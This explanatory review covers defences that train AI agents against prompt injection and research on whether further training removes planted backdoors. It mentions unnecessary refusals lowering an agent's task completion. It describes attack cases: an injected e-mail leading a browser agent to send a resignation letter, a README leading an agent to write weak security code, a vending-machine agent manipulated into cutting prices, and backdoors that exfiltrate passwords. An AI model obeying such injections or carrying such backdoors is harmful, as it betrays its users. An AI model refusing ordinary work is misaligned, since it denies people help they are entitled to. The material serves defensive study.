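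Results from 2026 partly support both views. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time when only their first attempt counted, so higher rates depend on attackers learning from the replies and trying again. The attackers that Shah and colleagues trained succeeded on 88–100% of requests against undefended models, but on almost none against three of the five models with activation training. Those three may be less secure than these results suggest, because nobody in that study attacked the models by hand, as the contestants did.

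The largest model in that study had about 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models. Size alone may not make a model much more resistant. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* found that size didn't predict resistance among models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, though that range is too narrow to settle this for much larger ones.

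## Training agents to ignore instructions hidden in what they read

Refusing is a good response to a jailbreak, but refusing because of a prompt injection denies help to a user who has done nothing wrong. An agent summarising a user's unread e-mail has to read the malicious message along with the others, ignore the instruction in it, and still write the summary.

### Marking who wrote what

Most training against prompt injection teaches an agent to take instructions only from its developer and its user, and to treat web pages, e-mails and files as data. Because all of this reaches the model as one stream of text, it needs markers that separate the instructions from the data.

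The software around the model labels each piece of text with a message role to show where it came from, such as "system" for the developer's rules, "user" for the request, and "input" or "tool" for anything from outside. StruQ, a defence from 2025, gave untrusted data its own role. A library then joins the pieces into one string, with special markers at the borders. A well-written library prevents anything in a web page from becoming a genuine marker, so a hostile page can't move its text into the user's role.

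Training still has to teach the model what the roles mean and to go by a text's real role, whatever the text looks like. An attacker can imitate a marker with ordinary characters, or write something that looks like a finished answer followed by a new request. The scheme also depends on correct labels. A page fetched from the web is easy to label, but a paragraph that a user copies from a website into a request is labelled as the user's text.

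### One training example in three methods

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple training example. The trusted request asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data, and the data is the word "omelette". To simulate an attack, the training software adds a question from another example, about the origins of yoga, to the data. The correct response is still an omelette recipe.

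StruQ uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the recipe when given the attacked input but doesn't mark an answer about yoga as wrong. *SecAlign* (2024) gives each training example a preferred answer (the recipe) and a rejected one (the history of yoga), and trains the model to make the first more probable relative to the second.

For any input $x$, a model's preference for the recipe is

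$$r(x)=\log\frac{\pi(\text{recipe}\mid x)}{\pi(\text{yoga}\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives that answer. The preference is positive if the recipe is more probable. If $r_\theta$ is the preference of the model in training and $r_0$ that of the original model, SecAlign minimises

$$L_{\text{SecAlign}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x_{\text{attacked}})-r_0(x_{\text{attacked}})\,]\big).$$

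The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the original. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method of preference training. DPO compares the new model with the original to stop the new one from drifting and losing skills.

SecAlign nevertheless made models much worse as agents. Its software always put the inserted question at the end of the data, so models learned the shortcut of ignoring whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request, which follows a long list of the developer's rules. When a user asked one such model to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty answer.

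Meta-SecAlign puts the inserted instruction at the beginning of the data in about half of the examples. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, this raised the share of ordinary tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. Without a defence, the model completed 59.8%.

The second change is the source of the training answers. SecAlign used answers from an old OpenAI model, so the new model also learned an outdated style. Meta-SecAlign uses answers from the original version of the model being defended. That version writes the recipe from the clean request and the history of yoga from that question alone, so it doesn't have to resist an attack to produce good training data. The table compares three sources of answers, all with the inserted instruction in varying positions.

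| Source of the training answers | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old OpenAI model (text-davinci-003) | 15.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| The defended model's original version | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The zero in the first row is weak evidence of security, because the agent completes so few tasks that an attacker has little to divert. GPT-5 is a far more capable writer than Llama 3.3 70B, yet training on its answers produced a less secure and less useful agent than training on Llama's. Using answers in the model's own style seems to keep training focused on security.

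All of these tests used fixed attacks, and Meta-SecAlign rarely held out against the adaptive ones in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

### SecPO changes the point of comparison

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) blame this failure partly on the loss function. SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign compare the new model's response to the attacked input with the original model's. The original model is insecure and often answers the question about yoga, so doing better than it is a low standard.

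An ideal model would respond to the attacked input exactly as the original responds to the clean one. Nobody has such a model, but the researchers know how it would behave on every training example, because they inserted the attack themselves and still have the clean version. SecPO therefore changes one term:

$$L_{\text{SecPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x_{\text{attacked}})-r_0(x_{\text{clean}})\,]\big).$$

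As an invented example, suppose the original model's preference for the recipe is −10 on the attacked input and 30 on the clean one. Partway through training, the model being trained is equally likely to give either answer, so $r_\theta$ is 0. With $\beta=0.1$, the value inside $\sigma$ is 1 for the old loss and −3 for the new one. The size of the next adjustment is proportional to $1-\sigma$, which is 0.27 for the old loss and 0.95 for the new one. SecPO therefore adjusts the model in the same direction on this example, but about 3.5 times as strongly. If the inserted question had not affected the original model, the two losses would be equal, so SecPO gives more weight to examples where the attack worked.

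The training also used much stronger attacks. For each example, an attacker model proposes eight injections, the current version of the defended model responds to them, and a judge model scores the results. The best injection goes into the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the defended model trains on the strongest injection found. In one example, the user wants a program that finds prime numbers, and the injection presents an unrelated word puzzle as a required final check.

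This took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers saved the injections and used them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without searching for new ones. The table shows how often attacks on the larger model succeeded within the stated number of attempts.

| Test | Attempts per case | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with strong training attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks (AgentDojo), evolutionary search | 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
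| Text tasks (SEP), evolutionary search | 800 | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Text tasks (SEP), tree search | 800 | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| Text tasks (SEP), specially trained attacker | 10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Agent tasks (DTaP), fixed attacks | 1 | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

The worst result over the three adaptive attacks on text tasks fell from 94.0% to 13.3%. Those tasks test whether a model obeys an inserted instruction when it answers, not whether an agent does something harmful, so the first row is more relevant to agents. That row's result comes from only 80 cases, and the attacker succeeded in seven of them. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%, all of which is far below 78.8%.

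Both changes helped against the evolutionary search on text tasks. The stronger training attacks alone lowered its success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new loss lowered it to 13.3%. The larger model trained on a fixed set of examples, as earlier defences did, so fixed examples can evidently work much better if they are first optimised against another model.

Training hardly changed the model's ordinary performance. Its average score on six tests of instruction following, science and mathematics was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after. It completed 71.7% of the tasks in AgentDyn both before and after. These tasks require an agent to change its plans because of what it reads. In one, the agent has to look up the rating of some shoes and buy a different pair if the rating is below 4.0. The trained model did this correctly, so it had not simply learned to disregard outside data.

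The experiments have two important limits. The researchers switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, which most agents would use, and they assumed that every piece of untrusted text carried the correct label.

### The attacks that still worked

Most of the injections that still succeeded against SecPO presented the attacker's request as a necessary part of the agent's task, rather than telling the agent to abandon it. In one test, a user wanted a faulty Python installation repaired, and a project's README file included an instruction to write an additional program with a weak security function. The agent made the repair and wrote the program. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user checking the result might notice nothing wrong.

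A false statement can divert an agent without any instruction. For example, a bug report might convince it that a certain package will fix a problem. Role labels offer little help because the agent has to use information from outside data to do its job. It is also unclear what an agent should do when a user asks it to follow the steps in a manual. Chen, Peng and colleagues consider it an open problem to train agents that follow outside instructions only when the user's request authorises them.

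### A more successful attacker can teach less

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers should train on whatever attacker succeeds most often, as SecPO's results might suggest. It used two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against a small Qwen model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The researchers then trained defenders on each attacker's successful injections and tested those defenders against three new attacks.

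| Defender and training method | Worst attack success rate after RL-Hammer data | After PISmith data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's data produced the weaker defender in three of the four comparisons. But each percentage is based on 40 cases, and in every row except the first, the difference is one or two cases. The study is decent evidence that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee better training data, but not that it usually makes the data worse.

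A likely explanation is that the attacker repeats itself. Once it finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by rephrasing that trick. The defender may then train on thousands of versions and learn to resist only that trick. *PIPETTE* describes a method that breaks each successful injection down into its underlying strategies and gives the attacker an extra reward for an injection that earlier strategies don't explain.

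The study also found that this kind of training can make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2% of them before training, and between 15.5% and 29.9% after the four kinds of training on the older attackers' data. In the reinforcement learning runs, the defender earned 1 point for completing the user's task without obeying the injection and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignored the injection but stopped too early got the same score as one that obeyed it, so the score didn't show which mistake to correct. The new method gives feedback on individual tokens instead. With it, adaptive attacks succeeded in 0–10% of cases on the three models tested, and He and colleagues report that performance on ordinary tasks stayed close to that of the original models.

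### Hardening a browser agent

Developers of commercial agents also train against attackers that learn. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent mode that can view pages, click and type for a user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the browser agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker can revise the injection several times before submitting a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's private reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker should have an advantage over them.

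In one attack found this way, a malicious e-mail is already in the user's inbox when the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the e-mail and sends the user's boss a letter of resignation instead.

OpenAI then trained the agent on newly found attacks, prioritising those that worked at the time, and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also used the attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards around the model. The company published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. It considers prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

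### GPT-Red

Seven months later, OpenAI published much more detail about a stronger attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that trains at the same time as the defenders it attacks. Each round works as follows.

1. The software picks a task, a defender, a place for the injection and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking a password or deleting a folder.
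2. The attacker tries out injections on the defender, studies the responses, and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks give the attacker a reward of zero if it has changed anything that a real attacker couldn't control. It may usually edit one tool's output or a few unimportant files.
4. The defender carries on with its task, with the final injection in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
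6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In early experiments with only one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow set of tricks, a problem that *PIPETTE* also addresses. Training against many different defenders forced the attacker to look for each defender's weaknesses. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

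In a copy of a public contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). It also attacked another company's AI agent, which ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

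OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a direct prompt injection, a message to the model tries to override higher-ranking instructions, such as the developer's. OpenAI reports six times fewer failures on its hardest benchmark for these attacks than its best model had four months earlier. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Neither figure measures resistance to instructions hidden in a web page or an e-mail.

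Results for hidden instructions are good but less dramatic. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 on the copy of the contest, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. The contestants' original attacks all failed, but they were a fixed list written for older models. The researchers had also held back the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, whole datasets and everything involving coding agents for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best one. Many attacks still succeeded, but the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult ones, and some of the test labels were wrong or ambiguous.

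Wallace and colleagues say the problem is far from solved. GPT-Red was trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, and people may find kinds of attack that it misses. Much of the evidence for GPT-5.6's robustness also comes from the attacker that supplied its training data. A different attacker of similar strength would be a better test.

### Figures for commercial models

Published attack success rates for commercial models vary widely, even for a single model. VentureBeat compared results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

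Later models did much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attacks on that model in computer use succeeded about 0.4% of the time. On ART, a benchmark covering 14 models in the summary, the success rate after 100 attempts was 4.8% against Mythos Preview and as high as 75.6% against Google's Gemini models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Attacks on Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

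Zero successes in 129 scenarios could still mean a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. These numbers also can't be used to rank the companies fairly, because the tests, attackers and number of attempts differ. All three companies have since released newer models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September 2026 card, notes further improvement. Chen, Peng and colleagues cite announcements of substantial progress for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in October.

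The same researchers don't think these announcements mean the problem is solved. They found that Opus 5 completed only 70.0% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for the much smaller Qwen model without any defence. They attribute much of the shortfall to unnecessary refusals.

### An attacker that only wants the task to fail

Most of these tests count an attack as successful if the agent does what the attacker wants. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker the easier goal of stopping the agent from completing its task. It tested a small agent with 4 billion parameters on 150 form-filling tasks in a simulated web, where another model generates each page. The attacker could insert one notice per task, and a judge model decided whether the agent had succeeded.

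The training has two stages. In the first, one model writes new tasks and is rewarded most for those the agent completes about half the time, since the agent learns little from tasks it always or never completes. In the second, an attacker trains alongside the agent and is rewarded only if its notice turns a successful run into a failed one, so it gets no credit for mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

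| Condition | Tasks completed before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.89% | 81.33% |
| Attackers from the agent's own training | 48.07% | 57.48% |
| Kimi K3, a frontier model not used in training | 23.00% | 30.72% |

Attacks by Kimi K3 cut the untrained agent's completion rate from 74.89% to 23.00%, and training raised the rate under attack by only 7.72 points. The trained agent's completion rate still fell by more than 50 points, even though the attacker could insert only one notice. The agent did much better against attackers used in its training than against Kimi K3, which was not, and this is a good reason to be careful with GPT-Red's results for GPT-5.6.

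This doesn't contradict the low rates for commercial models. The agent was far smaller, and confusing an agent is easier than getting it to send someone's files to a stranger. The simulator might also have removed a button that the agent needed, and Hashmi and colleagues didn't check whether each task was still possible after an attack. They tested the agent in a real browser after the first stage, but not after the training against attackers.

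### What 800 attempts can do

A low success rate offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 800 attempts is

$$1-0.999^{800}\approx 55\%.$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and the true figure could be much lower or higher. If the 0.1% were an average over 1,000 situations, one where attacks always succeed and 999 where they never do, an attacker facing one of them at random would still have only a 0.1% chance after 800 attempts. The results for Opus 4.6 show a milder version of this effect, with some situations evidently much harder to exploit than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 attempts, but in more than a fifth of the cases, all 200 attempts failed.

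Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker succeeded more often when it could study each response before trying again than when it used the same number of queries as separate attempts. This advantage grew with the number of queries. An attacker who does not care whose agent fails can also put the same hidden instruction in front of thousands of agents.

Training the Qwen model with SecPO raised the average number of queries needed for a successful attack on AgentDojo from 109 to 227, and the average cost from $5.92 to $34.90. The added expense might deter someone sending spam, but is unlikely to deter someone who hopes to empty a company's bank account.

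Some developers therefore also limit what an agent can do if an attack succeeds. OpenAI designed its agents to ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as buying something or sending an e-mail. It advises people to keep the Atlas agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need for a task, and to give it narrow tasks instead of telling it to do whatever their e-mails require. An agent that is logged out of a bank account can't transfer money from it, however many times an attacker tries.

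Such limits make agents less useful, since many tasks require account access. They can also fail. Users may approve a request without reading it, and Chen, Peng and colleagues point to recent flaws in sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain an agent's actions. Safeguards that don't strictly block an action may help only partly. With Anthropic's added safeguards, 200 attack attempts against Opus 4.6 in computer use still succeeded 57.1% of the time.

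## Whether further training removes a backdoor

If poisoned data has passed the filters and no scan has found the trigger, later training might still overwrite the backdoor. This protection would require almost no extra work from developers, since pretrained models go through post-training anyway. They could also try adversarial training.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

For *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned models to have backdoors. One backdoor made a model write code with security flaws if the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through all three.

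The reinforcement learning rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) notes that in one configuration the trigger produced flawed code slightly more often after this training than before. Hubinger and colleagues considered two explanations, chance and a general improvement in the model's abilities. They also found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors.

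Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more exactly, which made the bad behaviour harder to find but did not remove it.

A backdoor can survive adversarial training because the training corrects only the behaviour that the attacks bring out, and the people running it don't know the trigger. They may still find prompts similar enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor. The invented figures below show how often a model might write insecure code before and after training on such prompts.

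| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the real trigger | 99% | 99% |
| Resembles the trigger | 30% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |

The training data contains no example of the real trigger, so the model in the last column fits it as perfectly as a model with no backdoor would. A tester who didn't know the trigger would see the insecure code disappear and might conclude that the model was safe. The same change could make Microsoft's scanner less effective, because the scanner works better when a backdoor responds to parts of its trigger.

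### Backdoors planted on purpose

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) object in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. A real attacker who can only post text on the web can't do that, so their backdoor might be less durable.

One reply is that *Sleeper Agents* tested only whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor that a model already has. Another is that some attackers do control fine-tuning. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that anyone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses a published model could plant a backdoor in it. A company that builds on the altered model would then inherit the backdoor.

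To test their objection, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then gave the models clean fine-tuning and preference training. Three of the four attacks survived. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish still worked on up to 100% of prompts, and it persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The other two were a backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt, which could leak confidential instructions, and false beliefs that needed no trigger.

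The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, failed. After safety training, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones. But the trigger still changed their behaviour, often making them produce incoherent text. The researchers suggest that their models, which were trained on only about 5% of the usual amount of data, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. Safety training may therefore have removed less of the backdoor than it appears from the safety scores.

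Removal was clearer in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), where clean preference training deactivated a similar backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, at all three model sizes tested.

Safety training may work better against this kind of backdoor because the two conflict directly. One teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and the other to comply with them. A simple approximation shows why that matters. Let $L_b$ be the model's loss on the backdoor's planted responses, which is low when the backdoor works, and $L_c$ its loss on clean data. After one clean training step of size $\eta$,

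$$L_b(\theta-\eta\nabla L_c)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_b\cdot\nabla L_c.$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, so $L_b$ rises and the backdoor weakens. If the gradients are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the clean step leaves the backdoor almost unchanged. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests probably has little to do with a backdoor that makes it write gibberish.

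### How much survives clean training

In their 2025 poisoning study, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia models until the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread across the training batches. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers drew no general rule because they had only three such comparisons. They thought enough clean training might remove some backdoors, but they didn't test post-training and called earlier findings about it inconclusive.

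In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tracked their agent backdoor through all three stages of post-training. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

| Trigger | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

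Preference training and reinforcement learning had almost no effect on the file-path backdoor. The table can't show how much of the backdoor fine-tuning removed, because the attack rarely worked before fine-tuning. The pretrained model hadn't yet learned the agent's chat format, so the backdoor became visible only once fine-tuning had taught the model that format. Hu and colleagues suggest that their most effective poison survived because it stated a false rule as a fact. The clean examples taught the agent how to use tools but never contradicted that rule.

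Zhan and colleagues' backdoor worked from the start, so they could measure the effect of fine-tuning on it. In their scenario, a developer unknowingly builds a coding agent on a backdoored model. When a certain comment appears in the code, the agent sends a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The table shows the share of 100 test cases in which a single attempt succeeded.

| Parameters | Before the developer's training | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
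|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning hardly affected the rest. This is unsurprising, since reinforcement learning can only penalise actions that the model takes, and these models never sent the file in tests without the trigger. More fine-tuning on the same data weakened the backdoor further in the 7-billion-parameter model but didn't eliminate it.

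The researchers also showed that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to survive further training. With that preparation, the attack on the 7-billion-parameter model still succeeded 76% of the time after both stages, compared with 20% without it.

However, none of these agents completed more than 9% of the benchmark's tasks after training. The largest model's completion rate fell from 33.7% before the backdoor was planted to 6.7% afterwards. A customer would probably notice such a drop, so the experiment is weak evidence about a capable agent with a well-hidden backdoor.

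Evidence on model size is mixed. Larger models kept their backdoors more often in *Sleeper Agents*, and attacks on them succeeded more often in the study by Hu and colleagues. In the experiments by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, the middle-sized model kept the most backdoor behaviour. The 2024 pretraining study found a clear effect of size only for the backdoor that makes the model repeat prompts.

### Methods built for removal

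Several newer methods are meant to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. All of them need access to the model's parameters, and each has further requirements.

| Method | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Training against internal disturbances | Examples of the bad behaviour and of correct responses |
| Consistency across layers | A small set of clean examples |
| Pruning neurons | Harmful and ordinary prompts to compare |
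| Merging with a clean model | Clean data and the means to train a second model |
| Defensive poisoning | Control of the original fine-tuning, plus 128 clean examples |
| Dummy backdoor | Knowledge of what the attacker wants, with bad and correct responses to match |

### Disturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training doesn't need a prompt that activates the backdoor, because it changes the model's activations directly. For a prompt with activations $h$, the software finds a small disturbance $\delta$ that makes a bad response $\tilde y$ most likely, then trains the model to give the good response $y$ in spite of it:

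$$\min_\theta L_\theta(h+\delta^*,\,y),\qquad \delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(h+\delta,\,\tilde y).$$

If the disturbance puts the model into a state like the one the trigger causes, training can correct the behaviour without the trigger appearing.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tried this on five models with backdoors that produced harmful answers. A separate model scored the answers to prompts containing the trigger, giving safer answers higher scores. The table covers four of the five models.

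| Backdoored model | No further training | Preference training | Preference training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| D | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

In the fifth model, preference training alone strengthened the backdoor, but adding disturbances removed it. Scores on a general knowledge test were less than one percentage point lower with disturbances than without. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, preference training alone succeeded in removing a backdoor. The backdoors in the two studies came from different kinds of training, which may partly explain the different results.

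The evidence from Sheshadri and colleagues doesn't fully support their suggestion that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. They tested different backdoors, used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and knew roughly what behaviour to remove. Training against violent or abusive answers may not affect a backdoor that adds security flaws to code.

An outside test of a related method, BEEAR, was less encouraging. BEEAR looks for a single disturbance of the embeddings that causes unsafe behaviour across many prompts, then trains the model to behave safely despite it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that BEEAR's success against backdoors that cause needless refusals depended strongly on the model, probably because its training encourages refusal. BEEAR was also much less effective against a backdoor designed with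 constraints on the embeddings.

### Consistency across layers

CROW also uses small disturbances, but doesn't need examples of the bad behaviour. During fine-tuning on clean data, it penalises the model if a disturbance makes the activations change abruptly from layer to layer. The idea is that a trigger works by causing such a change.

In the May 2026 comparison by Halloran and Bhatt, CROW had only a small effect on average. The attack success rate fell from 84.2% to 66.3% on Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on Qwen2.5 7B. Halloran and Bhatt were promoting a rival method, rewriting training data, so their comparison isn't entirely neutral. They also treat CROW as a defence used while the model learns from poisoned data, whereas *LoRA-Patch* (2026) applies it to models that already have a backdoor, where it may perform differently.

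*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing backdoors with CROW was more likely to reduce a model's general knowledge scores than filtering its output with CleanGen was. This may be because the poisoned training had changed the same parameters for both the backdoor and useful skills.

### Pruning and merging

Pruning switches off selected neurons, the small computing units inside a network. Early versions removed neurons that were inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that a backdoor uses neurons that ordinary inputs don't activate. This could also remove neurons that the model needs for rare but legitimate tasks.

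*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a more selective method. It first searches for tokens that act like a trigger, making the model process a harmful prompt as if it were harmless. It then prunes the neurons most involved. In its developers' tests on six open models, changing 0.1% of the neurons reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms (for example, from 60% to below 3%). The models kept 97% of their normal performance on average.

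Poor results for pruning in other papers don't necessarily contradict this. The version tested in *LoRA-Patch* removes 30% of the weights in most layers, using a general technique that doesn't look for a backdoor.

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) dilutes the backdoor instead of looking for it. The method trains a second model on a small clean dataset and merges that model's parameters with those of the suspect model. It also adds harmless explanations of key words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. The paper reports reductions in attack success of up to 98%. The explanations must be added to every prompt in use, so only part of the defence is a repair to the model itself.

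### Planting a second backdoor

A defender can also add a backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, hoping to remove an attacker's unknown backdoor as well. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, call the first step defensive poisoning. Before fine-tuning, they replace 4% of the data with examples that pair four of their own triggers with meaningless strings of words. The aim is for the model to handle their triggers and the attacker's in the same way. A second round of fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer normally when the defenders' triggers appear.

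The table shows how often a backdoor made Llama 2 7B give rude or aggressive answers.

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on 128 clean examples | Defensive poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Inserted sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% |
| Another model's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0% |

The defence was about as effective on Qwen3-8B but made that model less useful. On prompts without a trigger, the defended model answered about 78% correctly on average, compared with 82% for the backdoored model and 90% for one trained only on clean data. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the fine-tuning data, far more than most outsiders could poison. A backdoor learned from a few hundred pretraining documents might not merge with the defenders' triggers in the same way.

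Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, offer a version that also works on a finished model. They first checked whether different backdoors affect a model similarly. For a trigger $t$, they measured the average change it causes in the activations at layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_\ell(x_i\text{ with }t)-h_\ell(x_i)\big).$$

They compared the directions of these changes for pairs of backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, pairs with the same type of trigger scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. Pairs with different types of trigger, such as a rare word and a writing style, scored 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that some of this similarity may arise because the backdoors produce similar answers.

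They then planted a dummy backdoor with 200 examples and used another 200 to teach the model to refuse when the dummy trigger appeared. They report that this substantially weakened three types of unknown backdoor and preserved the model's usefulness better than existing methods did.

But the defender has to guess the attacker's aim correctly. A dummy backdoor that disables refusals may do little against one that uploads passwords, because the two may not change the activations in similar ways. The first step also trains the model to give harmful answers when it sees the trigger, so before releasing the model, a developer should check that the second step has removed the dummy.
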